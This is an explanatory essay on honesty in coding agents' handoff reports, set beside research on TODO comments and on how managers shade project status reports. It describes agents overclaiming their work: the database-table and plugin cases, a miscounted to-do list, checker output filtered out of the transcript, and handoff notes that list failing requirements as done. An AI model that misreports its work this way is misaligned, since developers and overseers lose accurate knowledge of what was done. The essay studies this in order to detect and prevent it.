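# Honest progress reports from coding agents that hand off unfinished work

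## What a handoff report is and what makes it honest

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads and edits files, runs commands and responds to the results until it finishes or stops for another reason. It then leaves a handoff report, an account of the work for whoever takes over. The report can be the last message in a chat, the description of a set of proposed code changes, or a progress file that another agent will read at the start of the next session. Few developers follow an agent step by step, so the report is often most of what they know about the work.

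*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a handoff that went wrong. A developer kept getting errors about missing database tables and asked an agent to repair the code that sets up the database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables. It reported that "This ensures tables exist" by the time two other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked the routine only after the developer objected. The routine processed the SQL (the instructions that create the tables) in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so it discarded them all.

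The agent had made the edits it described. But it had no basis for extending its claims from calls in the code to tables in the database, and its wording gave the developer no reason to check.

### What a session leaves behind

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, turns some of that text into tool calls (such as opening a file or running a command), executes them and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. The harness also records every tool call and its result in a transcript.

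Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, identify three records in a session: the plan the agent states, the log of what it executed, and the report it writes at the end. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the harness records each call in the log as it happens, so anyone can use the log to check the other two. The transcript is the log together with the results.

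Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on trust in automation grew up around displays and logs that a designer had built. A developer who delegates to an agent instead reads the agent's own description of what it did, which supervisors of machines have not usually had to rely on. The developer could read the transcript, but transcripts are long. In their study, sessions that contained any tool calls averaged about 65 calls.

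The transcript has weaknesses too. The agent does not write it, but it chooses the commands and so influences much of what gets recorded. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Any warnings on other lines would have been missing from both the transcript and the report.

Handoffs don't only happen at the end of a chat. When an agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before merging it into the main code, the accompanying description is its handoff report. An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, which usually sends back a condensed summary. The delegating agent is then in the developer's position, with a report to read and little else. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the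 agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

An agent's final report can omit doubts raised earlier in the work. In an audio-playback case from Yang and colleagues, an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent told the user as fact that the component carried no audio, although nobody had isolated it as the cause of the silence.

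### Three tests

A claim, from here on, means one checkable statement in a report, such as "all tests pass". A handoff report is honest if it passes three tests:

1. The records support each claim.
2. No claim covers more than the agent actually checked.
3. The report discloses every gap that would change what the reader does next.

The requirements of support and scope follow the rules that Yang and colleagues used to label reports. They called a claim faithful if the records supported it for the scope, conditions and state of the code that it described. They called it unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicted it, or if it asserted something identifiable beyond what the records established. A missing test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful. Applying these rules depends on the quality of the records. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 user-disputed claims unresolved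 because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

An overclaim is an unfaithful claim that exaggerates what the agent did or verified. Overstated success was by far the most common problem in that collection. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of reports in a separate random sample.

Their labels treat support and scope together. The two seem worth separating, because a claim with some real evidence behind it is harder to catch than one with none. In another of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, an open-source harness, and tested whether it would initialize. The test used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test result was true, and a reviewer could have found it in the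 transcript. But the agent's assurance also covered OpenCode's actual services, which it had not tried with the plugin. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the mock-client result and the time, then added that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked".

An honest report also needs disclosure, because an agent can meet the requirements of support and scope by writing very little. "I made some changes to the database code" would have been accurate in the opening case but useless to the developer. Yang and colleagues note that an evaluator that rewards only the absence of false claims favors omission. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 software tasks, in which a model grades each attempt against criteria written by senior engineers. The benchmark treats both claims of work the agent never performed and "concealing important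 failures" as violations of truthful reporting. Of the 90 criteria that concern truthful reporting, 66 can fail an attempt outright, a higher share than for any of the other seven qualities graded, including whether the code works.

A report is a summary, so disclosure can't mean listing everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to only about one action in eleven. Most of the other ten are of no interest to anyone. The developer with the missing tables did not need to know which files the agent had opened, but did need to know that nothing had yet shown that the tables existed, which would have been a reason to check before relying on the fix. An undisclosed gap is a missing part of the requested work that the agent does not mention. Silent scope reduction is doing less than the user asked without saying so.

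Disclosure is the least mechanical of the three tests because it depends on who is reading and what they are about to do. An unhandled case in a rarely used option may be unimportant to someone who will keep working on the code tomorrow but important to someone about to release it. An agent often won't know which reader it has. An agent can also hedge too much: hedging every sentence avoids overclaiming but hides real progress, and the next person may redo work that was fine.

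### Intent and success are separate questions

"Honest" usually describes a person's state of mind, but the three tests apply it to the text of a report and don't require finding out what the agent knew or meant. A reviewer only has to compare the report with the request and the records. The developer in the database case lost the same amount of time whether the agent misread its own routine or knew the routine was broken. The drawback of ignoring intent is that a slip and a deception get the same label. Anyone trying to fix the behavior at its source would want to tell them apart, but a person deciding whether to merge the code usually doesn't need to.

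The honesty of a report is also separate from success at the task. An agent can leave a job unfinished and report it accurately, as the suggested wording for the plugin would have done, or do the work and misreport it. In one session collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held only 10.

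So a reviewer can't tell whether a report is honest just from whether the tests passed or the task was completed. Heiner and colleagues therefore have their grader read the transcript and the final report as well as the code. An attempt whose code works can still fail because of one confident claim that the work doesn't support.

### Unfinished work is ordinary

Honest accounts of unfinished work matter because coding agents mostly do not finish large assignments. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models in a simulated software company on 101 development assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must get the rest of the information from 26 simulated colleagues and from workplace records, some of which conflict. The researchers then run private tests that the original code fails and a correct implementation should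 pass. The two leading models passed about 63% of these tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

An assignment counts as solved only if all its tests pass, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), published in the German trade outlet KIberblick. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. An assignment with one failing test counts as unsolved even if the rest of the work is good, so these figures don't measure how much useful code the agents wrote.

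To test whether the scattered requirements were the problem, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start. Its share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but the number of assignments it finished did not change.

Completion rates are higher on other kinds of work. The benchmark by Heiner and colleagues gives agents single requests with a five-hour limit. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, passing 52.2% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on simulated days of general office work. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without a prohibited action, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Even at the best of these rates, many handoffs are missing something.

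SWE-CoWork also shows such handoffs directly, because each agent has to write a handoff note at the end. According to Cornelißen, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. In 49 runs it stopped with assigned work unfinished. Anyone who took over from those notes would have started with an inaccurate list of finished work. But not all 255 need be unfaithful claims in the sense above, because the tests were private and an agent could have checked a requirement sensibly and still missed what a hidden test checked. The detailed analysis covers only this model, and its colleagues were played by a language model, so the rate may not carry over to real teams.

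### Where much of the evidence comes from

Benchmarks can show what agents do on invented assignments. Several studies of what agents report to real users rely on the same public collection, SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues at Stanford first released in April 2026. Its sessions come from developers who installed a tool called Entire.io and switched on its logging. The tool saves a transcript of each agent session in the project's repository and links it to the resulting code. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories that contain these logs, keep those whose licenses allow redistribution, and remove personal details and passwords. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

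The people in it are early adopters of a new tool who work publicly and don't mind strangers reading their sessions. It contains no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

The collection also leaves out sessions that developers gave up on, because the logs never reach the repository if the developer throws the agent's output away. This omission is less obvious but probably more serious for the study of reports. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much it could matter. A judge model, meaning a language model that applies a written standard, rated the success of the sessions they do have at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. Nobody knows the true share. Some of the worst handoffs are probably among the missing sessions,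 though a developer can abandon a session for many reasons unrelated to the report.

The studies that use SWE-chat also overlap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues drew their own random sample, but started their collection of disputed claims from 1,221 reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had already marked. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had covered three separate sets of developers. Most SWE-chat sessions also come from a single harness, Claude Code, which supplied 85% of the April release and 68.8% of the September one. Agents also changed between the two releases. The share of agent-written code that ended up in developers' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, so a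 rate from the spring of 2026 may already be out of date.

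## How developers mark unfinished code, and what they leave unmarked

Developers were handing over unfinished code long before agents existed, and many admitted it in notes they left in the code. Researchers have collected these notes for more than a decade. They are useful to compare with agents' reports because they show what people disclose about their own work and what happens to those disclosures.

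Technical debt is a shortcut in code that makes later work harder or riskier. Ward Cunningham, the programmer who coined the metaphor, described it as "not quite right code which we postpone making it right". Self-admitted technical debt (SATD) is debt that its author has acknowledged in writing, most often in a comment, which is text in the source file that the computer ignores. Many of these comments start with TODO or FIXME. A developer of the diagramming tool ArgoUML wrote "TODO: This method is too complex", and a comment in Apache Ant, a tool for building software, read "TODO no methods yet for getClassname". The ArgoUML method presumably worked and was only hard to maintain, but the Ant code was missing something. The next person to work on the code most needs to know about missing pieces.

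### How common admissions are, and how long they last

Potdar and Shihab began the systematic study of these comments in 2014. They read more than 101,000 comments by hand and listed 62 phrases that tend to signal an admission (Farias, Santos and colleagues, 2016, *Investigating the Use of a Contextualized Vocabulary*). In the four projects they studied (Eclipse, Chromium OS, Apache HTTP Server and ArgoUML), between 2.4% and 31% of files contained admitted debt. More experienced developers introduced most of it, and neither time pressure nor code complexity correlated with the amount. A TODO is therefore not a reliable sign of a rushed beginner. Experienced developers may take on harder code, or they may notice shortcuts sooner and be more comfortable admitting them.

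Bavota and Russo repeated the work in 2016 on 159 projects, with more than 600,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and 2 billion comments. They found an average of 51 admissions per project. About 30% concerned the quality of the code, while known defects and missing requirements accounted for about 20% each. The number of admissions grew over time because developers kept adding new ones and left many old ones in place.

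Admissions last a long time. Potdar and Shihab found that developers eventually removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of them, depending on the project. In the projects Bavota and Russo studied, even the admissions that developers fixed survived for more than 1,000 commits on average. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* that some stay for over ten years. They take this as a sign that not all admitted debt is bad and that some of it may be fine to leave. That seems right, but the next person to read the code can't tell whether an old TODO is a warning that still applies, a decision to live with a flaw, or a note that everyone forgot to delete.

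### When the comment disappears

The removal rates above count comments, but a comment can disappear without anyone repairing the code. In *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) checked what had happened to the code, using data that Maldonado and colleagues had gathered on five Java projects (Camel, Gerrit, Hadoop, Log4j and Tomcat). Of 3,727 comments admitting technical debt, 2,243 had disappeared, and the share ranged from 31% in Hadoop to 85% in Log4j.

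The researchers kept the comments that belonged to a method, a named block of code that does one job. They dropped false alarms, such as comments that had only been moved with their code or reworded. For the remaining 1,691, they compared the file just before and after the comment disappeared. The totals for the five projects are as follows, where a class is a unit of code that holds methods.

| What happened to the code | Comments | Share |
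|---|---|---|
| A developer changed the method | 779 | 46% |
| A developer deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| A developer deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |

Fewer than half of the comment removals came with a change to the method the comment was about, and some of those changes may have been unrelated to the debt. In Tomcat and Log4j, about 60% of the comments disappeared because the surrounding code was deleted. Zampetti and colleagues call most of these removals accidental.

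Not all of the other rows are cases of neglect. One comment in Camel suggested that certain lookup methods could be removed, and a developer resolved it by removing them. In Gerrit, a developer deleted a request for a better sorting method and explained that the existing order was reasonable. In Tomcat, someone deleted "TODO SERVLET3 async" with the message "Remove completed TODOs" and changed no code, but the project's history suggests that an earlier commit had done the work.

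Telling these cases apart depends on the commit message, the short description a developer writes when saving a set of changes. It is probably the nearest human equivalent to an agent's final message. Zampetti and colleagues found that only 131 of the 1,691 removals, about 8%, had a commit message that acknowledged the admission directly or indirectly. They used a measure of shared wording to pick out 148 likely pairs of comment and message, then read those by hand. This filter would have missed messages that described the repair in completely different words, so the true share may be somewhat higher. However, before setting the cutoff for shared wording, they checked 300 random pairs and found that most of those below it contained no acknowledgment.

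Zampetti and colleagues also compared developers' recollections with the project history. The fourteen developers who answered an earlier survey by Maldonado and colleagues named bug fixing as one of the main occasions for removing admitted debt, but Zampetti and colleagues could link only 4.6% of the commits to a bug fix. Fourteen people is a small group, and developers don't always label a bug fix as one. Still, the gap is a reason to check people's accounts of their own work against the records, as well as agents' accounts.

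A short comment can also mark a large job. In 339 of the 779 cases where a developer changed the method, the change affected more than half of its lines.

### Where developers admit debt, and why they hold back

Across 103 open-source projects, developers admitted to unfinished work about equally often in code comments, commit messages, pull requests and issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and planned work). Admissions in code comments are the easiest to count, but a developer who only searches the code for TODO will miss much of what colleagues have disclosed.

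*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) links more than 225,000 admissions to the surrounding Java code and finds most of them inline, near definitions, conditional statements and error-handling code. Programmers have to decide in these places what happens in each case, including the awkward ones, which may be why some put off part of the decision.

Developers disagree about whether comments are the best place to record technical debt. In a survey by Cassee, Di Penta and their colleagues, about half of developers said it would be better to discuss debt in an issue tracker than in the source code. About 30% would use a negative tone to signal priority or interpret it that way. The researchers also found that open-source developers attach links, such as bug identifiers, to admissions of debt they consider urgent. A link seems a much better signal than tone, since a reader who doesn't know the author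 can follow it without having to guess the author's mood.

Developers write some admissions only because someone else reviews their code. Kashiwa, Nishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Modern Code Review*, found that 28% to 48% of admissions entered the code during review, and that reviewers' requests accounted for 20%. If an agent's code goes in without review, the agent loses one of the usual occasions for writing an admission.

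*Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Wilson, 2023) reviews a 2021 survey by Zampetti and others that compared developers in industry and open source. The two groups were more alike than different, but developers may admit less debt when an admission could damage their careers. Wilson adds that the word FIXME appears 18 times in a small open-source project he contributes to, and almost exactly as often in the much larger code base he works on at his job. He can't tell from the count whether he is less comfortable with debt at work or comfortable with a fixed amount of it anywhere.

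### Debt that nobody admits

Wilson's difficulty applies to all of these figures. A count of admissions depends on how much debt exists, how much of it developers notice and how willing they are to write it down. A project with few TODOs may have clean code, or its developers may be reluctant to record debt.

One way to look for the remainder is static analysis, in which a program checks code for known problems without running it. A comparison of SonarQube, a static analysis tool, with SATD-Detector, which looks for admissions in comments, found that only 19.47% of the debt items turned up in both. This is surely partly because the tools look for different things. A static analyzer can detect a duplicated setting or a needlessly tangled function, but it has no information about what the customer asked for. A comment can record that a feature is missing even where the surrounding code is flawless.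 Neither method can therefore replace the other, though the low overlap doesn't mean that developers concealed the other four-fifths.

Admissions are also a poor guide to where bugs are, at least for whole files. In *Examining the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality*, Wehaibi and colleagues studied five projects and found no clear trend. In some, the files with admissions had more bug fixes, and in others the files without admissions had more defects. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) reports that Potdar and Shihab, and later Bavota and Russo, found no relationship between admissions and measures of code complexity either. A single TODO may sit in a file with dozens of unrelated methods, and the 2024 paper re-examines the question for individual methods. For now, a file without TODOs can't be assumed to be finished.

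### Admissions about AI-written code

Developers now admit in code comments to problems in code that a model wrote for them. In *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments that mention an AI tool and found 6,540 distinct ones from November 2022 to July 2025. Of these, 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. The researchers read those 96 and kept 81 as real admissions of technical debt in which AI had played a part.

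In many of the 81 comments, developers admit gaps in their own understanding as much as problems in the code. One developer wrote "TODO: Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". Another wrote "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT". In 34 comments the developer was unsure whether the AI's contribution was right or complete, and in 22 the developer blamed it for a problem. In another 19, AI helped with existing debt, for example by drafting tests.

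Missing or postponed testing made up 21% of the admissions, compared with about 2% in an older collection that Maldonado and colleagues labeled by hand. Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that developers let a model produce the first version and put off checking it. This is plausible, but the way they selected comments could explain much of the difference. People often write "generated by ChatGPT" next to a function because nobody has checked it. Developers who tested the code had less reason to mention where it came from, and the search would miss those who didn't. The sample had only 81 comments, so its percentages are also rough.

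By contrast, 89.8% of the 137 software professionals in Bangladesh surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said they regularly verified AI-generated code. Both results can be true, since the survey covers what people say they normally do and the comments come from occasions when developers didn't verify the code.

All of those comments concern AI-written code, but what agents themselves admit matters more for handoff reports. The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 525 such comments written by agents, taken from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. The agents' comments were slightly more technically detailed than those of human developers. Most concerned design problems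 or requirements that the agent had not fully met. Some topics were specific to agents, such as how the agent had interpreted a requirement in the developer's prompt. But both agents and people often described a problem without giving clear guidance on how to resolve it.

Agents do admit technical debt in code, in some detail, but we can't tell from a collection of 525 admissions how often they do so when they should. Measuring that would take a set of known gaps in agents' code and a count of how many the agents had marked.

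### Debt in AI-written code that carries no note

Static analysis gives some idea of how many problems coding agents could disclose. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran analysis tools on the code just before and after each of 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants. They attributed a problem to the assistant only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such problems, 89.3% of which were code smells, meaning code that works but is likely to be hard to maintain. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem.

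Most were minor, but not all. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed with an error when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later.

In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were still there. Comparing this with the human figures doesn't show that debt from AI gets fixed faster than debt that people admit. The AI commits are mostly recent, the problems are of a different kind, and some of them must have disappeared when somebody deleted the code, as many of the Java comments did. Jahan and colleagues also caution that a flaw in AI-generated code only becomes debt if it stays long enough to make later changes harder.

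Duplication is harder to catch. An agent that doesn't know a function already exists may write a second one that does the same job with different code. If someone later fixes a bug in the original, the copy keeps the bug. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared every new function with every existing one. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match. On average, agents scored 0.2867 and people 0.1532.

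The difference is large, but it comes from one project. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of functions compared, so if agents' pull requests added more functions, that would explain part of the gap.

The researchers then used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Reviewers were mostly neutral about both agents' and people's work. They expressed less anger and disgust and somewhat more joy about agents' work, but also more sadness. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents' code looks plausible enough to hide the duplication, so technical debt builds up unnoticed.

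This goes further than the data. A polite reviewer may have missed the duplication, noticed it and asked for a change, or decided it didn't matter, and an emotion score can't distinguish these cases. The emotion program was also trained on general English, not technical discussion. The study shows only that agents duplicated more code in this project and that reviewers in the wider set showed no sign of being harsher on agents. Even an honest handoff report will omit a duplicate that the agent didn't detect, so a reviewer has to search for it.

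*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 academic and practitioner sources on debt in AI-assisted development and found no standardized benchmark for it, so better measurements may take a while.

### What makes an admission useful

These studies mostly describe what developers do. They did not compare styles of comment, so advice on how to write a good admission rests partly on their findings and partly on inference.

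The note should be at the code it concerns, where most comments of this kind have been found. We infer that this placement helps, because the person about to edit the method will see the note without looking for it. A developer who deletes the method also deletes the comment, whereas an entry in an issue tracker stays open until someone remembers to close it. The tracker is better for deciding what to work on next, so for anything urgent it makes sense to put the issue's identifier in the comment, as open-source developers already do.

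A note on unfinished code should also name what is missing. Brahmi and colleagues found that both people and agents often leave out how to resolve the problem. One comment in Hadoop read only "TBD not very clear", so a reader had to guess what its author found unclear. A better note describes behavior that someone can observe, such as "accepts dates in the past". If the author is unsure, the note should include what has been checked so far. One developer in Al Mujahid and Imran's collection did this for input validation code that Copilot had written, noting that it "should be verified" because it "works but doesn't mean it works all the time".

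The note should also state the condition for removing it, so that a later reader can decide whether it still applies. Admissions often stay in the code after everyone has forgotten them, and one in ten of those that disappeared from the Java projects did so with no change to the method. Stating a condition might also get the debt repaid sooner, but that is a guess. When someone does remove the note, the commit message should give the reason, which happened in only about 8% of cases. A short message is enough, like this one from a Tomcat developer: "Fix a TODO: Only set JSpFactory if not already set".

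Precision matters more now that agents read these notes as well as write them. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that improves code through small pull requests. Engineers there wanted AI to handle TODOs because they struggled to find time for them, and the agent was easy to configure to do this. If a TODO is vague, an agent may just pick an interpretation, whereas a colleague can ask the author what it meant.

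In the database case from the start of the previous section, the agent could have left a short comment beside the calls it had added: "TODO: not yet run against an empty database. Confirm that the tables exist after startup, then delete this note." The developer could have acted on it before restarting the server. But the developer was reading the agent's message, not the code, so the agent would also have needed to include this warning in the handoff report.

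## How people shade the status of software projects

People have more reason to leave things out of a status report than out of a TODO in code. The report goes straight to someone who can cut the project's budget or replace its manager, while the TODO may go unread for years. Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect.

The CONFIRM reservation system, a joint venture that included Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car, is a notorious example. When the $125 million project failed, senior managers said its true state had surprised them and blamed employees for not disclosing it, according to *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014). Managers in that position have their own reasons to say that nobody told them, so their account may be incomplete.

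A report can also be wrong when nobody is hiding anything. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes error, a manager's honest misjudgment of the status, from bias, the tendency to make the status sound better than the manager believes it is. Most of the research on people is about bias, but error matters at least as much for the comparison with agents because it can occur without any motive to mislead.

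### What makes people keep quiet

Smith, Keil and Depledge tested the mum effect, the reluctance to report bad news, in an experiment described in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001). Participants in such studies read about an invented project in trouble and say whether they would report it. Smith and colleagues varied how much harm would follow if the participant stayed silent and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. People who felt more responsible for reporting the news were less reluctant to do so.

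Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. As before, participants who thought the news should come out felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to people inside the organization. But this time, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, so managers can't count on a sense of duty to bring them bad news. Whether the project involved wrongdoing made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed how people respond.

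Other experiments suggest that the organization's climate, time pressure and the chance to shift blame also affect whether people report bad news. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, add that people who report bad news often lose face. All of these experiments measure what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what they do when their own job is at stake.

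### How often managers shade their reports

Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated in 2007 that 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of reports are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. Keil and colleagues explain that the work grew out of a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. The figures are therefore closer to informed estimates than to a count of reports checked against the real projects. Pessimistic reports mislead the reader too, as when a manager understates progress to keep expectations low.

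A 2009 survey by three of the same researchers covered 561 project managers who reported to executives. Optimistic shading lowered the quality of their reports. How much they shaded depended partly on the executive's power, how well the executive communicated, and how much the manager trusted the executive. Thompson, Iacovou and colleagues warn in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) that putting a senior executive in charge of a project may increase misreporting.

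*The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) also reports that projects with better status reporting tend to perform better, based on separate surveys of people who send status reports and people who receive them. The influence may run in both directions, since a project that is going well is easier to report on honestly.

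### Nine projects under audit

Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine IT projects in one US state to see how shading happens. They interviewed 95 people, some more than once. An oversight board's auditors reviewed monthly reports, and the board could stop a project's funding by withdrawing its certification. They found misreporting on eight of the nine projects.

On one project, managers reported the work as complete when about 31 days of it, worth roughly $150,000, remained. They had moved the rest into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3" that were too small for the board to oversee. Managers on another project met their deadlines by silently reducing the scope of each release. Interviewees believed that the auditors checked only whether something arrived on each date.

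A supervisor on a third project knew that the staff training could not finish on time. An auditor could have worked this out from details in the monthly reports, but the supervisor told the researchers, "I didn't mark it as a risk factor". The reports might have passed a check of each separate claim, but they did not clearly disclose the expected delay.

Distrust could also make a project look worse than it was. When auditors asked one project manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the system next, he said no. The team had known the order of the counties for a month but had not set dates. The head of the agency soon complained that the project had no schedule.

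The auditors had doubts about the managers' reports. Two of them rated their confidence in the monthly reports of 33 projects, most often at 70% and never at 100%. Even so, they were uncomfortable with the word "lying". One described a natural instinct to think "I can overcome this problem, so I won't report it this month". A manager who thinks this way may honestly expect to fix the problem in time.

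### Why projects stay "90% complete"

Some projects show what researchers call the 90% syndrome: they reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and take roughly twice as long as planned. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a chip project scheduled for 34 weeks. It appeared to be 79% complete at the deadline, but tests of the first prototype then revealed major problems, and tests of the second found more. The team finished in week 81.

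Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, reproduced the pattern in a simulation of a NASA software project. He traced it to the team both underestimating the work and being unable to measure progress precisely, because so little of it was visible. Suppose a team expects a job to take 100 days when it will really take 200. After 90 days, with little else to go by, the team reports in good faith that the job is 90% done, when it is actually 45% done.

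Ford and Sterman add that errors can pass an imperfect quality check and surface only when a later stage depends on the faulty work. The work then goes back to people who had counted it as finished. Schedule pressure makes this worse because checking is one of the first things teams cut back on. An engineer at a manufacturer told them that the team had not yet analyzed how a part might fail: "We just don't have time to do it."

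Concealment adds to this. In a companion paper, *The Liar's Club*, Ford and Sterman (2003) simulated another chip project, planned for 39 weeks. They compared a version in which people in the early stages reported every known error with one in which they hid them all.

| Simulated result | Nothing hidden | All known errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Week 62 | Week 77 |
| Total work, compared with the original scope | 134% | 200% |
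| Errors left in the finished product, as a share of scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

When staff in the model hid every error they found, the project seemed to move faster for most of the original schedule but finished 38 weeks late. It finished about 23 weeks late even when they hid none, so concealment explains less than half of the delay. The model can't measure how often people hide errors, but Ford and Sterman estimated from their fieldwork that staff on the real project had hidden about half of those they found.

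The paper takes its title from weekly meetings at a defense contractor, where team leaders all hid that they were behind schedule. Each hoped someone else would admit to a delay first, because the deadline would then be extended, giving everyone time to catch up. A leader who exposed a colleague's problems could expect retaliation, and if all of them confessed, management would blame them all. Silence was the safest choice for each leader, though it hurt the project. In another case, engineers at an electronics company put off revealing problems to avoid the paperwork that a design change required, rather than out of fear.

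### Small losses at each level

Reports often pass through several people before they reach the decision-maker. Suppose each of three levels of management leaves out one in five of the problems reported to it. Of 100 problems, 80 get past the first level, 64 past the second and 51 past the third. The decision-maker hears about roughly half of the problems, though nobody along the way left out very much and each person may have thought of it as summarizing.

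Real losses are less regular. They do more damage if people hold back the most serious problems, and less if the first level removes trivial ones and the rest pass everything on. A column in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's uses the term "green shift" for the result, in which the status looks greener after each political filter. Agents that report through other agents also add levels, whether or not politics is involved.

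### Which causes could apply to an agent

Several of these causes apply only to people with something to lose. Managers in the state study dreaded hostile questions at public meetings. Other work that Keil and colleagues summarize found that people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. An agent has no career, and it is at best uncertain whether it can feel embarrassed. The team leaders' silence also depended on meeting the same colleagues repeatedly, whereas an agent with no memory of earlier sessions has no reason to fear grudges. Whether training gives models something that works like a motive is a separate question.

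Other causes need only a certain arrangement of the work, and these could plausibly apply to an agent:

- **Someone judges the reporter by the report.** If approval depends on how the account reads, rosy accounts will tend to do better, whatever their author intends.
- **Checking is expensive.** An agent may have a limited budget, or no access to the service its code is supposed to work with. Skipping the check saves effort now, and someone else pays for it later.
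- **Nobody has defined "done".** In the database case, the agent could treat the job as done once the calls were in the code. The developer needed the tables to exist.

The 90% syndrome could also affect agents, since an agent can misjudge how much work remains without any wish to please. Studies of people suggest where to look for problems in agents' reports, but only experiments on models can show whether models misreport for the same reasons.

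### Remedies and the evidence for them

The evidence is mixed on whether independent review makes status reports more honest. Keil and colleagues concluded that auditing can make reporting worse. Managers who thought the scrutiny unfair or useless became more evasive, and the auditors took this as deceit or incompetence and scrutinized them more. In one case from the same study, though, pressure seems to have worked. On a project to track weaknesses in bridges, the state had paid out half of the contractor's budget for 10% of the promised functions. The reporting changed after the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, and the auditors eventually eased off. In a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, people were more likely to shade their reports on projects that lacked controls.

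These results could both be true, since controls can help in general and still backfire when people resent them. Nine projects in one state, with unusually public meetings, are too narrow a sample to show how often that happens. Resentment may matter less with agents. A reviewer can also read an agent's transcript, while the state's auditors relied heavily on what the agencies chose to send.

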